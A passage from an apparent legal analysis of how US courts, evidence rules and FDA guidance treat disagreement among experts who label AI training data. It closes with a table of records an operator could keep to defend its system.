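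The size of the conflict depends on which models count as similarly accurate. In the main experiments, a model qualified if it was at most ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. On employment data, the best model was 77.6% accurate, so a model with only 67.6% accuracy would have qualified. A provider could fairly object that nobody would have chosen such a model, so its disagreement proves little.

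More importantly, resampling doesn't add new experts, so the conflict ratio could be close to zero even if all the models reproduce one expert's unusual cut-off. To measure the effect of expert disagreement, the provider could train one model on each expert's labels and calculate the ratio across those models. If four of the 11 models trained on the Glasgow consultants' labels rated a patient as needing urgent care and seven did not, the ratio would be 4/11, or 0.36.

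### American review of agency decisions

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". This standard concerns the agency's reasoning. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The Court rejected the withdrawal of a car-safety rule because the regulator had not properly considered requiring airbags.

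A person whose federal benefits depend on an AI system could argue that the agency knew its experts disagreed and ignored the disagreement. If the disagreement affected many cases, it might well be an important aspect of the problem that the agency had to consider under *State Farm*, although that decision didn't involve labelling.

*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) is a closer precedent. Specialists disagreed about whether a planned dam would harm water quality and fish, and opponents wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to do another environmental study. The Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts. The Corps won because it had considered the contrary evidence, obtained independent advice and explained its conclusion.

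The Court considered real disagreement among experts in *Marsh*, but those experts were advising on one project, not labelling training data. The ruling would help an agency that had compared its experts' standards and chosen one for stated reasons, but it would be of little help if the agency's contractor had assigned each case to whichever expert was free.

Courts have also rejected models that don't fit the facts. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted arbitrarily by applying a general air-pollution model to a chemical that didn't behave as the model assumed. This flaw is similar to using labels that measure the wrong thing, but the case involved no labellers.

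Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An agency therefore can't defend an old decision with a later study showing that its chosen experts were reliable, though the study might support a new decision. These rules apply to federal agencies, and many states have similar laws for their own agencies. Private banks and hospitals are not subject to them.

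### Due process and the Houston teachers

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a court applied this rule to an algorithm. The school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test scores, and could end a teacher's employment for a low score.

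The company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. The district didn't check them. The federal court found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, although data-entry mistakes or faulty code could cause errors. It therefore allowed the claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

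But the court rejected the teachers' argument that the system was too irrational to be constitutional. Governments may use blunt tools that have some rational connection to a legitimate aim. So the case offers little support for the complaint that a better or different method would have given another score, but strong support for the complaint that a person can't check the score at all.

The Houston scores came from students' test results, so the court did not consider disagreement among labellers. A comparable claim against a system trained on expert labels would be that nobody can reconstruct which labels, voting rule or model version produced an output. To answer that claim, a public employer would need to let the affected person, or an independent expert, recalculate the score and have mistakes corrected. Secrecy is a weak defence. The court accepted that the company could keep its trade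 secrets, but noted that the district could then be barred from using the scores in this way.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court reviewed a formula that Idaho used to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities who received public health insurance. The court found that the formula was unreliable and violated due process. Its developers had discarded a large share of their records because of errors and gaps. Those data problems are closer to bad labels than the secrecy in Houston was, but the court still didn't have to decide what should happen when qualified experts disagree.

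### Expert and machine-generated evidence

An AI output can also become evidence in a trial, for example when a hospital uses a system's reading of a scan to defend a diagnosis. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider whether the method has been tested, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether it has been peer reviewed and generally accepted.

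A challenger could ask who labelled the test cases, since a model tested on labels from the same experts who trained it may score well only because it reproduces their judgments. The party offering the output as evidence could respond with results from an independent panel and show how much those results vary with the choice of panel. Disagreement among experts wouldn't automatically exclude the evidence, since opposing experts regularly testify in the same trial.

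*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability test to expertise based on experience. The Supreme Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, and said a judge might ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. A court could ask the same about the people who labelled an AI system's data, although *Kumho* concerned an engineer's inspection of a failed tyre.

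In the New York murder case *People v. Hillary* (2016), one DNA-analysis program linked the defendant to a sample and another gave an inconclusive result. The court excluded the first program's result because the police laboratory had not done its own validation study, not because the programs disagreed. Although no labellers were involved, the defect was comparable, since the output depended on which program the prosecution used.

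A machine's output sometimes reaches court without an expert witness. Rule 901 already requires evidence that the machine is what its owner claims, which may include showing that its process gives accurate results. Proposed Rule 707 would also apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments.

Rule 707 is not in force. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. To take effect, it needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress must have time to object. Under the normal timetable, it can't take effect before 1 December 2027. The proposal doesn't mention disagreement among labellers, but a judge applying it could examine labels when deciding whether the system was based on sufficient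 data.

Baker and Hobart (2025) advise American judges on these questions in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*. They say judges don't need to know how to label data, but should know that a dataset's quality affects accuracy, and may need expert testimony about it. They also note that case law on AI is limited. The guide isn't binding, but it gives challengers a respectable basis for asking about training data.

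### Expert reference labels for medical devices

Medical-device regulators give much more specific advice about disagreement than the AI Act or the courts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on testing software that helps doctors find disease in images. The FDA calls the answers treated as correct the *reference standard*, and the process of establishing them *truthing*.

Where clinicians supply these answers, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report:

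- the number of clinicians, their qualifications and their instructions
- the clinical information they had and the criteria they applied
- how the manufacturer combined their answers
- how the process accounted for inconsistencies between them

The guidance also says that clinicians who set the reference standard should not take part in the study that tests the device. Otherwise, the study would compare their readings with answers they had helped to choose. If a biopsy or later follow-up can establish whether disease was present, the manufacturer may not have to rely on opinion.

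The FDA goes further in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices more generally. It asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard and how they handle unclear or missing results. Where applicable, it also asks them to assess how much clinicians differ from one another and from their own earlier answers.

The trial of IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's interpretation, used a demanding reference standard. Three trained readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the patients' eyes, and the trial used the majority grade. The readers had wider and more detailed images than the AI system received. With these images, they could avoid errors that the system and ordinary graders would both make, although a different group of readers might still have set the boundaries between grades differently.

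FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. But a manufacturer that used the method the FDA recommends would have useful evidence of reasonable care, and a patient could point to a manufacturer's failure to measure disagreement among experts. Neither argument would settle a negligence case, because a device can perform well in a trial and still be unsuitable for the way a hospital uses it.

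### Document review by disagreeing lawyers

In American litigation, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In *technology-assisted review*, or predictive coding, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns to classify the rest. Courts have accepted this method for more than a decade, although lawyers often disagree about which documents are relevant.

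*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a case involving about three million emails, was the first published American decision to approve computer classification of documents. The judge cited research comparing the method with human review, including a study in which two teams of reviewers agreed on only about 70% of the documents. The court treated that disagreement as a reason to doubt that manual review was the gold standard rather than as a reason to reject computer classification.

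The English court in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016) approved predictive coding partly because a computer would apply a senior lawyer's approach to all the documents more consistently than dozens or hundreds of junior reviewers would. This reasoning is sound if the aim is consistency. But the selection then depends on one lawyer's idea of relevance, and another senior lawyer might have produced a different set of documents.

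Herbert Roitblat, a specialist in legal search, explains that inconsistent labels make the trained system perform worse, and that the inconsistency tends to grow with the number of people who label documents. He notes that lawyers have rarely examined the problem. Statistical methods can reduce the inconsistency but may be expensive. Using fewer reviewers is cheaper, but it hides the disagreement without showing that the remaining reviewers are right.

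By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the judge who had decided *Da Silva Moore* considered it settled that courts would allow a party to use the method. He added that it should not face a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. The opponent's main protection is a test of the results. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the court's order set out a test with 3,000 documents for reviews that used the technology:

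1. Take 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant.
2. Add 500 that reviewers had marked irrelevant.
3. Add 2,000 that the system had excluded without human review.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the subject label all of them without seeing the earlier decisions.

This test can reveal both the system's errors and the reviewers' inconsistency. It still uses one lawyer's opinion as the final standard, but the opposing side can examine and dispute the results.

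In *Progressive Casualty Insurance v. Delaney* (2014), a federal court refused to let a party switch to predictive coding after it had agreed to another method. The court was concerned that the party had broken the agreement without consulting the other side and had not been open about the new process. Disagreement among reviewers was not the court's concern.

These cases support the use of imperfect labels, but they are hard to apply to decisions about people. A party searching for documents must make a reasonable and proportionate effort. If it finds 8,000 of 10,000 relevant emails, the court may accept the result, because the missing emails often repeat what the others contain. But a patient wrongly denied treatment gains nothing from the system's success with other patients. The opposing sides in litigation also have lawyers who can negotiate in advance how the system will be tested,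 while a loan applicant usually learns about the system after the decision.

### Records for a defence

An operator should keep records while it builds and uses the system, because it may not be able to reconstruct them once a dispute begins. Detailed records can also help the other side. For example, a rejected applicant could use a bank's file to show that most experts would have approved the application. But without a file, the bank can't show that it considered the disagreement at all. To protect the experts' privacy while still recording who labelled what, providers can replace names with codes and keep the key separately.

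The table includes some records that no law expressly requires. The rule or ruling beside each record shows where it would be useful. The American agency and due process cases bind only public bodies.

| Record | What it would help to show | Rule or ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the labelling instructions | What the experts were asked to judge | AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV |
| The experts' qualifications and how they were chosen | That others in the field would accept their expertise | FDA guidance; *Kumho Tire* |
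| Each original label, with the expert's reasons | That the operator knew about the disagreement and considered it | *State Farm*; *Marsh* |
| Agreement between experts and on repeat readings | How uncertain the reference labels are | FDA draft guidance of 2025 |
| The method for settling conflicts, with dated reasons for choosing it | That the explanation was not invented afterwards | *Chenery*; Annex IV |
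| Signed results from a test set labelled by independent experts | That accuracy means more than copying the original labellers | AI Act, Article 15 and Annex IV; Rule 702 |
| Results from models trained on other experts' labels | How much a person's output depends on the choice of experts | Annex IV on accuracy for specific persons or groups, as Frohnapfel and colleagues interpret it; Rule 702 |
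| The model version, code and input data for each decision | That an independent expert can reproduce the output | Houston teachers' case |
| The explanation given to the person | That it described the procedure actually used | C-203/22; AI Act, Article 86 |
| Complaints, corrections and human overrides | That people could have mistakes put right | Houston teachers' case |
| A blind second review of a sample of outputs | That the system still works after deployment | *Broiler Chicken* |
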